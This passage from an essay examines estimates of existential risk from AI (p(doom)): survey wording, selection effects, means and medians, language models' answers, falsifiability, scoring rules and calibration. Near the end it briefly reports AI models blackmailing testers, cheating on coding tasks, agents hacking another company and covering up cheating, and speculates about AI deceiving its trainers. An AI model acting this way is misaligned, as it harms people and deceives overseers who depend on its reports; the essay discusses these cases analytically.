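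| 59 safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% (34%) | Event and deadline |
| 89 members of a Harvard audience, March 2026 | As in the first row | None | 40–60% before, 60–80% after | Condition: companies largely unimpeded |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks | 2030 | Panel mean of 10% or more for 18 risks | Event and deadline |

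The Delphi figures are the least comparable with the rest. A single severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, so a "catastrophe" in this study may leave nearly everyone alive. The 24 probabilities also can't be added up, or combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, treating them as independent would put the chance of at least one at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

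The two tournament groups can be compared directly because they answered the same question in the same months. The experts' median was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. When Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament, they mention only "roughly a 3% chance", which a reader could mistake for the view of both groups.

### Who answers

The lowest answer from any of the 59 safety leaders was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible is unlikely to make a career of reducing it, so many of the leaders were probably worried before they started. They may have studied the question more closely than anyone else, but we can't tell from their median how studying it would change an open-minded person's estimate.

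Anonymity doesn't seem to explain high figures of this kind. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, a post about an earlier survey of people working on AI risk, noted that three previous anonymous surveys produced notably lower estimates on similar questions.

Selection may bias estimates in the opposite direction among AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to end in disaster also have a reason to choose other work.

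Critics of the 2023 survey worried more about who replied to the invitation, since only 15% did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior researchers and people keen to be heard. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI.

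Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered these criticisms in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few unconcerned researchers could have quit partway in protest. Grace writes that funding for such work has been easy to find, and that much of it is used to pay respondents so that more of them take part.

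Her best evidence comes from within the AI Impacts sample. Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so people with a passion for AI safety didn't produce the overall 5% median.

But respondents may differ from other researchers in ways that this comparison misses, and a small difference would be enough to change the headline. In the question with several outcomes, about 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, and 42% gave less. If *x* is the share of non-respondents who would have given less than 5%, the median of everyone invited falls below 5% when

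0.15 × 0.42 + 0.85*x* > 0.50

or when *x* exceeds about 51%. So the median would drop if non-respondents were only nine or ten percentage points more likely than respondents to choose a low figure. It might not drop far, perhaps to 3% or 4%. A different result from the same survey needs no assumption about the people who stayed silent: 38% of 2,704 respondents, or about a thousand published AI researchers, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts argues that this kind of finding is useful even if the forecasts are unreliable, because it refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

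The tournament had its own selection problems. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters). One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. If so, the gap between the groups may partly reflect personality as well as knowledge of AI. Nobody has tested this, though giving the participants a personality questionnaire would be a start.

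The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their mean risk estimate was already 50.5% before Soares began. An hour later it was 56.9%. Of the 35 people who moved to a different bracket, 29 moved up. The shift was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. There was also no comparison group that heard the opposite case, and a good talk arguing it might have lowered newcomers' estimates by just as much.

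### Small changes of wording

AI Impacts assigned the three versions of its extinction question at random, so differences between the answers should come from the wording or from chance. Extinction through human inability to control AI cannot be more likely than extinction through AI advances in general, which also includes, for example, a war fought with AI weapons that people fully control. But answers to the narrower question were higher, with a median of 10% instead of 5% and a mean of 19.4% instead of 16.2%. The standard error of the difference in means, calculated from the published sample sizes and standard deviations, is about 1.2 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 3.2 points. The same pattern appeared in the 2022 survey, which had far fewer respondents. Perhaps respondents found a disaster easier to imagine when given a specific cause.

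The 100-year deadline left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, a drop that could easily be chance. Respondents may believe that nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. Asking the same people about 10, 100 and 1,000 years could help distinguish these explanations.

The question with several outcomes produced another inconsistency. "Extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction and permanent disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that machines better than people at everything would exist. Both differences should raise the probability, yet the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, below the 14.4% to 19.4% from the questions about extinction alone. Nearly everyone answered one question of each kind, so differences between respondents can't explain the gap. People may assign the worst outcome a lower probability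 when they also have to divide the 100% among extremely good, neutral and mildly bad futures.

Wording affects forecasts of when AI will arrive even more. The researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence, defined by *tasks*, a 50% chance by 2047. It gave the full automation of labour, defined by *occupations*, a 50% chance only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues also found that the date depends on whether the survey fixes the probability or the year. High-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when people named the year by which it would be 50% likely, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Anyone who calculates p(doom) by multiplying a chance that superintelligence arrives by a chance that it kills everyone, as in the formula for conditional odds above, carries this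 uncertainty into the result.

### Percentages, odds and words

The largest known effect comes from a survey of the public that the tournament's organisers ran alongside it. College graduates who answered in percentages put the risk of extinction at a few per cent. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 30 million, several hundred thousand times lower.

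The organisers changed two things at once, so their result cannot show whether the odds format or the examples lowered the estimates. Commenters on the announcement disagreed about this. One argued that people meet percentages mostly in contexts such as elections, where the plausible values run from 5% to 95%, and meet "1 in X" when they think about lotteries. Another thought that the examples mattered more, because they acted as anchors, numbers that pull later estimates towards themselves. An experiment with four groups would separate the two explanations:

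| | No examples, or everyday ones such as a coin toss | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The organisers compared something like group 1 with group 4. If the format is responsible for the tiny numbers, group 3 should also give them. If the examples are responsible, group 2 should give them too.

Experts might not be affected as strongly. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller effect on experts would matter. If the "1 in X" version lowered the AI experts' median only a hundredfold, the median would fall from 3% to 0.03%.

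AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that respondents who answer 5% actually have a tiny probability in mind. Someone who believed the probability was 0.0001% but felt they had to give a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, which are hard to interpret as rough versions of a tiny probability. And people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures, even though they have had more opportunity to compare AI with other rare dangers.

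The first two arguments are strong against rounding but weaker against the possibility that many people have no number in mind until they are asked for one, and then use the scale to judge what a reasonable answer looks like. The third argument is stronger, but people who already feared AI are more likely to have thought about it a lot. AI Impacts also notes that the enormous drop has been observed only once, and that nobody knows whether answers after such prompting are more accurate. The lightning example may influence an estimate of 1 in 30 million as much as the percentage scale influences an estimate of 5%.

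Some polls use words instead of numbers. Public First surveyed 2,100 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, in the week after the Anthropic researchers' posts. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the poll, says that 63% saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity. That total combines 17% who considered it almost certain, 20% who considered the risk significant and 26% who considered it moderate. A "moderate" risk of extinction could mean 1% or 30%, so the 63% can't be converted into a p(doom).

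Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a similar poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 30% found it "very plausible" that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it "somewhat plausible". These answers are even further from a probability of extinction, because a person can find it plausible that a risk will exist without expecting the disaster to happen.

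Brackets can influence people's answers too. The Harvard audience chose among seven, of which four began at 40% or higher and one covered everything under 5%. An attendee who believed 0.01% and one who believed 4% would have ticked the same box. Unsure attendees may also have been drawn to the middle option, 40–60%, which was labeled "roughly a coin flip".

### Means and medians

The general question in the 2023 survey yields two headlines, "researchers say 5%" and "researchers say 16%", and both are correct. Ten invented answers show how:

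0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%

The median is 5%, the midpoint of the two central answers. The mean is 163/10 = 16.3%, and 12 of those 16.3 points come from the last two people. If the most worried person changed her answer from 70% to 100%, the mean would rise to 19.3% and the median would stay at 5%. The real answers are similarly lopsided, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%.

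Averaging the odds geometrically, as in the earlier example of two colleagues, doesn't work here because one answer of 0% brings the group's figure to zero, whatever the other nine people believe.

The median better describes what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is a reasonable way to combine forecasts if every respondent is equally likely to be right, because it allows for the possibility that the worried minority is correct. The choice can also affect whether concern appears to have changed. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

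Neither figure shows how much forecasters disagreed. Among the superforecasters in the tournament, the highest estimated probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

### The answers of 241 language models

Language models' answers vary much less than researchers' answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question word for word in November 2026, running each query five times and averaging the results. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 among the researchers. Averaging five runs reduces the variation somewhat, but Kauk's reliability figures imply that single runs would have had a standard deviation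 of only about 6 percentage points.

If 241 people had reached nearly the same figure independently, it would be impressive evidence of something. But these models learned from largely overlapping collections of human writing, so they may share the same errors. Suppose that *n* estimates are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

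*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is 241/121, or about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is fewer than ten. Nobody has measured the real correlation, which would require knowing the right answer, but there is little reason to think it is low.

The explanations also suggest that the models are repeating human estimates. About 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters, and the models may have relied on such sources in other cases without mentioning them. Kauk concludes that the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgment and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' later training. He warns that AI systems may give users the impression that humans agree when they don't. If people adopt the models' 10% and publish it, later models will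 learn from their statements too.

The models did not simply reproduce the survey's answers to its general question, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. One possible reason is that Kauk's prompt asked the same question but first described four possible causes of disaster, including AI systems that escape human control. Among human researchers, the median was 10% when the question mentioned loss of control. Running the query again without the list of causes would show whether the list made a difference.

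More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the figure rose from 7.0% at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. Release date made no clear difference to the estimate, although newer models agreed more closely with one another. Price is a rough stand-in for capability, so Kauk leaves open the possibility that stronger models' estimates are beginning to reflect some information about their own capabilities. Stronger models may equally have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk, much of which comes from people who are worried about it. Kauk proposes training models without any published estimates and checking whether they still answer 10%, which could show whether they are repeating those estimates or using information about their own capabilities.

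## Could any outcome show that the stated odds were wrong?

Many critics doubt that waiting to see what happens would settle the large differences between these estimates. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in September 2026 that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict them. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she said in a CNN report carried by Scripps News.

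People who call p(doom) unfalsifiable may mean any of three things. The claim may lack a deadline or a definition, so nobody can say when it has failed. A probability such as 10% is compatible with doom either happening or not happening. And if humanity died out, nobody would be left to record that the pessimists were right. A speaker can fix the first problem in one sentence by giving a deadline and a definition, but the other two problems apply to even the most careful forecast of extinction.

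### Claims without a date

No one can ever show that "AI will one day kill everyone" is false, because as long as people are alive to check, the day may still be ahead. No number of safe years can establish that "AI will never kill everyone" is true. If either claim has a deadline, survivors can check it once the deadline passes. Readers can check Hubinger's forecast in September 2036, but Yampolskiy's 99.99% has no reported deadline, so they have no date on which to check it.

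A forecast with a remote deadline is not much easier to test than one with no deadline. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites nine forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5% probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, a date none of them will live to see.

A date also needs its own justification. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that dangerous capabilities could exist by 2030 without anyone deploying them, and that deployed systems could still fail to defeat the safeguards or to kill everyone. He also wants forecasters to name the observations that would change their minds, which would give readers something to check before the deadline. The part of Hubinger's post that newspapers quoted includes no such observation.

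### Probabilities that fit either outcome

Only forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% can be flatly contradicted by a single event. But an outcome can still favour one number over another, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much. Suppose September 2036 arrives and AI has not killed everyone. A forecaster who said 1% had given this outcome a probability of 99%, and one who said 10% had given it 90%. The ratio is

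0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

so a reader who had found the two forecasts equally credible should now be about 52% confident in the lower one. If the choice had been between 10% and 95%, the ratio would be

0.90 / 0.05 = 18

and the same reader should be about 95% confident in the lower one.

Each further non-event multiplies the ratio by 1.1, provided the non-events are independent. Favouring 1% over 10% by 20 to 1 therefore takes ln 20 / ln 1.1 ≈ 31.4 non-events, which rounds up to 32. If each non-event is a safe decade, that is 320 years. The decades would not be fully independent, since whatever made one safe would probably help make the next one safe too.

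| Forecasts compared | If nothing happens by the deadline | If the catastrophe happens | Non-events needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% | Favours 0.38% by 1.03 | Favours 3% by 7.9 | 113 |
| 1% and 10% | Favours 1% by 1.1 | Favours 10% by 10 | 32 |
| 10% and 50% | Favours 10% by 1.8 | Favours 50% by 5 | 6 |
| 10% and 95% | Favours 10% by 18 | Favours 95% by 9.5 | 2 |

Survival past a stated date is therefore a serious test of very high odds of catastrophe by then, but it barely tests low odds. The top row compares the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians from the 2022 tournament. If humanity reached 2100 safely, that would be only very slight evidence in favour of the superforecasters' median.

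However, very high odds are often conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares's, for example, apply only if someone builds superhuman AI. Ten years in which nobody builds it would therefore not count against their estimate, but several years of people living safely alongside it would be strong evidence against it.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *Prophecy* (2026), judges the predictions without waiting for an outcome. In a passage that The Irish Times quotes, she writes that they are "all over the place because we are clueless," and that this suggests they contain little information about the world. The spread does show that many forecasters must be far from any single correct answer, but some may still be closer than others. Véliz herself thinks the superforecasters probably are.

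### Scores that only survivors collect

For extinction, the third column of the table is imaginary, because nobody would be there to compare the forecasts. This also spoils the incentive that a proper scoring rule is meant to provide. Let *p* be a forecaster's real probability of extinction and *r* the number she reports. If humanity survives, which she expects with probability 1 − *p*, her Brier score is *r*². If it doesn't, she should receive a penalty of (1 − *r*)², but nobody is left to impose it. Her expected loss is therefore

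(1 − *p*)*r*²

If extinction leaves no one to score the forecast, a forecaster who believes extinction has probability *p* but reports *r* expects a quadratic (Brier) penalty of (1 − *p*)*r*². For any *p* below 1, this is smallest at *r* = 0. A forecaster who thinks extinction is 50% likely expects a penalty of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 if she says so, and no penalty if she reports zero. The logarithmic score has the same fault, because her expected loss is −(1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), which is also smallest at zero. Both rules are proper, meaning that an honest report minimizes the expected penalty, only if the forecast is scored whatever happens.

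Ordinary forecasting often has the opposite problem. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) observes that the public often judges forecasters only after a disaster. When only disasters count, the expected Brier penalty is *p*(1 − *r*)², where *p* is the true probability of disaster and *r* is the stated probability. This penalty is smallest at *r* = 1, so a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster. In the paper's simulation of 10,000 observations, one forecaster made the best use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all the observations, the good forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Among roughly the largest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

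After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior skill. After the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted on appeal. People who comment on AI face both distortions. After a disaster that people survived, they would be judged best if they had warned of it. But on extinction itself, only reassurance can ever earn a good score, because no one would be left to credit a correct warning.

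Extinction is only one part of p(doom), though. Disempowered humans would still be alive, and some of them might remember who had predicted it. If *w* is the chance that someone is left to collect the score after doom, the expected loss becomes

(1 − *p*)*r*² + *pw*(1 − *r*)²

which is smallest at *r* = *pw* / (1 − *p* + *pw*). Suppose a forecaster's p(doom) is 20%, half of it extinction and half disempowerment, so that *w* is 0.5. Her best report is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If there will certainly be witnesses, *w* is 1 and her best report is her honest 20%.

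Forecasts of disempowerment are hard to score because nobody can observe on any given date that a loss of control is permanent, and the AI systems in control might not let people publish the result. Forecasts of large but survivable catastrophes are much easier to score because most people would be alive to check them. Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest of these at less than 0.5% by 2030.

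### Does survival hide the danger?

Some philosophers think that survivors also misread their own history. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, on each of which there is a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and suppose that nine eruptions in ten destroy all life. About 500 planets have no eruption, 50 have one and survive, and 450 die. On the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50 geological records, or 9%, contain an eruption. An inhabitant who took 9% as the true rate would be far too low. (The 9% comes from the same formula as the forecaster's best report, with *p* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.1, because in both cases only worlds with witnesses count.)

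In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this effect makes people systematically underestimate the frequency of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and other catastrophes that could destroy all observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could be alive to observe. An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), introduced an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure the size of the error.

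Bostrom had made a related argument with the physicist Max Tegmark in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, prompted partly by fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. They reasoned that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to appear, every observer will look back on at least that long without a sterilising disaster, however common such disasters are. They therefore used the ages of habitable planets, rather than the Earth's own survival, to estimate an upper limit on the danger.

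Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence that the danger is low. Take two hypotheses about the planets above, an eruption risk of 50% and one of 10%, and suppose that our own planet shows no trace of an eruption. The chance of this is 0.5 on the first hypothesis and 0.9 on the second, so the evidence favours the lower risk by 1.8. It can be divided into two steps:

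| Evidence | If the risk is 50% | If the risk is 10% | Ratio in favour of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planet still has inhabitants | 0.55 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
| Its record is clean, given that it has inhabitants | 0.909 | 0.989 | 1.09 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

Thomas argues that the first row supplies the evidence missing from the second. People who worry about the shadow look only at the second row, where the clean record seems to provide almost no evidence. Over a long history the two effects cancel, and the observed frequency of eruptions is a reasonable guide to the true one.

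Thomas compares the dispute to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. A catch of large fish normally doesn't show how many small ones are in the pond. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of its holes is a sign that there are no small fish. Thomas thinks our survival resembles the second case. His conclusion depends on treating one's own existence as ordinary evidence, which is harder to justify when the number of observers depends on the outcome. He discusses that worry and rejects it.

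If Thomas is right, people alive in 2036 can treat their survival as evidence in the usual way, using the ratios of 1.1 and 18 calculated above. This doesn't fix the survivors-only score, because a forecaster chooses what to report before she knows whether anyone will be alive to score the forecast. The long record of life on Earth is also of limited use here, whoever is right about the anthropic shadow, because it includes volcanoes and asteroids but no superintelligent AI.

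### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome. Lerch and colleagues mention earlier work on "influential forecasting" in business, where a forecast may affect which products a company develops or advertises. Warnings about AI are usually meant to influence what happens. If governments respond to a warning and no catastrophe follows, the forecaster may have been wrong, or she may have been right and helped prevent it.

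Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if governments do nothing and at zero if they regulate strictly. She thinks there is a 75% chance they will regulate, so her overall figure is 0.25 × 40% = 10%. Her colleague also says 10%, but he thinks regulation makes no difference. If governments regulate and there is no catastrophe, the outcome favours her view by a factor of about 1.1 (1.00/0.90). If they do nothing and there is no catastrophe, it favours his by a factor of 1.5 (0.90/0.60). Readers who know only that both of them said 10% can't tell whose view the outcome favours.

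New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports Hinton's estimate as a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years if AI "is not strongly regulated". Low odds may depend on the opposite condition. A reader's comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggests that some optimistic forecasters already assume governments will ban or curb the technology. If so, it would be a mistake to cite their low odds as a reason not to regulate.

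Unclear conditions also let forecasters excuse a failed prediction. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, told CNN that superintelligence is going to happen "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it". If it doesn't happen, almost any safety law could count as a deliberate step. A forecaster can avoid this problem by saying in advance which measures would be enough and giving separate odds with and without them. Only one of the two forecasts can be tested, but it will be clear which one.

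### The case against doom as a theory

Scripps News presents Khlaaf's objection to the lack of deadlines as part of a wider complaint that people who predict extinction say little about how it would happen. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone makes policy. Blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, he said, but laws and controls on supplies have kept the weapons rare. Khlaaf noted that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet.

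Soares replied that such details are beside the point. He fears an AI that could start from almost nothing and develop its own nuclear weapons, or something more advanced. According to The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh calls this unknowable threat the hardest scenario to argue against and compares people to a dog trying to grasp nuclear war. Soares has a reasonable point, since one can expect a chess champion to beat a beginner without predicting a single move. But that expectation rests on thousands of recorded games, and Soares has no comparable record for superintelligence. His claim also doesn't depend on any particular mechanism, so when Xing or Khlaaf shows that one mechanism is unlikely to work, that doesn't weaken it.

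A more specific claim can sometimes be tested before the event. In 1942, scientists on what became the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and found that it could not. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends the same discipline for AI. The calculation is a good example of how to take a prediction of doom seriously, but Bethe had well-understood equations for heat and nuclear reactions, and nobody has equally reliable equations for the goals of a future AI.

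The fullest version of the charge of unfalsifiability comes from three founders of Mechanize, an AI company. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that a theory of how present training methods shape an AI's motives ought to predict something about present systems. If it predicts nothing until superintelligence arrives, they say, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They write that millions of people use AI models every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's way of arguing to theology because, in their view, the pair did not foresee that language models would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards said that their theory had been compatible with this all along.

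Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from present systems, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. They say this looks like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all recognisably human vices. But a theory that gains support from bad behaviour must also lose support when that behaviour is absent. Suppose such incidents had a 90% chance of appearing by now if AI drives are alien, and a 60% chance if they are not. Their appearance favours alien drives by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Their absence would have favoured the other theory by a factor of 0.4/0.1 = 4. On this point, the alien drives theory is therefore more testable than its critics allow.

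Friendly conversation is weaker evidence because companies train chatbots to be friendly. A model with dangerous goals and one with good goals might both behave well in a chat, and the likelihood ratio would then be close to 1. Barnett and colleagues object that, by the same reasoning, a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know from long experience that few co-workers are poisoners, and we have no such experience of superintelligent AI.

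One reader, replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical because the dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. The reader added that if a person can already work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, a superhuman AI could presumably do so too. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't establish whether the probability is 1% or 95%. Normal Tech's critical essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* concedes that "by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late", but that doesn't establish the probability either.

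Andy Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, accepts that nobody can clearly test the predictions now. He says the same is true of nuclear deterrence theory and forecasts of war with China, which people rightly take seriously. He distinguishes untestable claims from claims that contradict science, such as those for perpetual motion machines, and thinks critics often conflate the two. He also argues that one experiment could not refute even Newton's first law, since a physicist who saw an object change speed unexpectedly would suspect a hidden force. This is a good answer to the view that untestable ideas are worthless, but it does less to support any particular number. Physicists came to trust Newton's laws through a great many accurate predictions, and forecasters of AI doom have no similar record.

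### Is confident optimism easier to test?

Huang's forecast of 0% by 2030 is in principle the most open to refutation, because a catastrophe would prove it wrong. But no one would be left to observe that, and survival would favour 0% over 10% by a factor of only 1.1. If a p(doom) of 10% is unfalsifiable because survival can't distinguish it from 1%, then 1% is unfalsifiable for the same reason. Survival would count most heavily against forecasters who say 95% and give a date.

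Other optimistic claims are easier to check, such as the claim that AI will not become very capable. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of having doubted at each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models since 2019 that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. Alexander is Pinker's opponent and his summary may be uncharitable, but progress did continue, and anyone who forecast that it would stop was wrong. That error removes one reason for optimism, but it doesn't show that capable AI will be dangerous.

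Barnett and colleagues base their optimism on a different claim, that developers can make AI safe step by step, as engineers did with cars and planes. They say models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer after their essay appeared, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of extinction claims, adds that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating. A pessimist can say that control got worse as capability grew, and an optimist can answer that people noticed the attack and survived it, so there was time to fix the problem. Barnett and colleagues had also listed reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score by cheating, as a plausible risk. But their essay doesn't specify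 how many such incidents, or how serious, would show that step-by-step improvement was failing, so their theory has the same defect they find in Yudkowsky and Soares's.

The disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy suggests why present evidence settles so little. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. The two men agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have in the past, and thinks personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as filters block spam. Yampolskiy says that an existential failure allows no second chance. A long series of small failures that people recover from would support LeCun's view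 of small failures, but it would not test Yampolskiy's claim about a failure that people cannot recover from.

Forecasts of a good outcome are easier to test because they can fail while everyone is still alive. Suppose one person gives 95% to a good AI future by 2040, under an agreed definition of "good", and another gives 50%. The first has given 5% to an outcome that isn't good, and the second has given 50%, so a mediocre 2040 would favour the second forecast by a factor of 0.50/0.05 = 10. It would not count against someone who said only that AI probably won't kill us.

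## Can a good record on other forecasts vouch for these odds?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but some of the people who make such forecasts have also answered many questions that have since resolved. A forecaster can cite that record as a reason to trust her odds on AI, even if she can't fully explain them. The record supports those odds only if it is long enough to show skill with very small probabilities and if that skill carries over to an event unlike any she has been scored on.

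### Building a calibration record

To check a forecaster's calibration, a scorer groups her resolved questions by the probability she gave, with those near 10% in one bin, those near 30% in another, and so on. He then calculates the fraction of events in each bin that happened. A graph of these fractions against her stated probabilities is her calibration curve. If she is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Overconfidence makes the curve flatter, because the events she gave 90% happen perhaps 75% of the time and those she gave 10% happen perhaps 25% of the time.

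The record below is invented and covers 300 questions.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Range expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 12 | 12% | 4–16% |
| 30% | 60 | 15 | 25% | 18–42% |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 34–66% |
| 70% | 50 | 36 | 72% | 57–83% |
| 90% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 82–98% |

The last column gives the range in which a perfectly calibrated forecaster's result would fall about 95% of the time. The range extends two standard errors either side of the stated probability *f*, and the standard error for *n* questions is √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*). The forecaster in the table passes in all five bins, but the ranges are so wide that someone whose "50%" events really happened 60% of the time would usually pass too.

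Testing small probabilities takes far more questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent events, the chance that none happens is 37% if the true probability of each is 1%, and 90% if it is 0.1%, so seeing none happen does little to show which is right. Measuring a frequency of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,600 questions. The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed in this range, with a median of 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts.

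### Calibration without knowledge

Anyone who always states the base rate, like the man in the earlier rain example who said 50% every morning, is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 events happen, and a man says 10% for each. A woman says 40% for 200 of the events, and 80 of those happen. She says 2.5% for the other 800, and 20 of those happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but her average Brier score is 0.0675 and his is 0.09, where lower is better.

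The Brier score can be split into parts that show where the difference comes from:

Brier score = calibration error + *b*(1 − *b*) − discrimination

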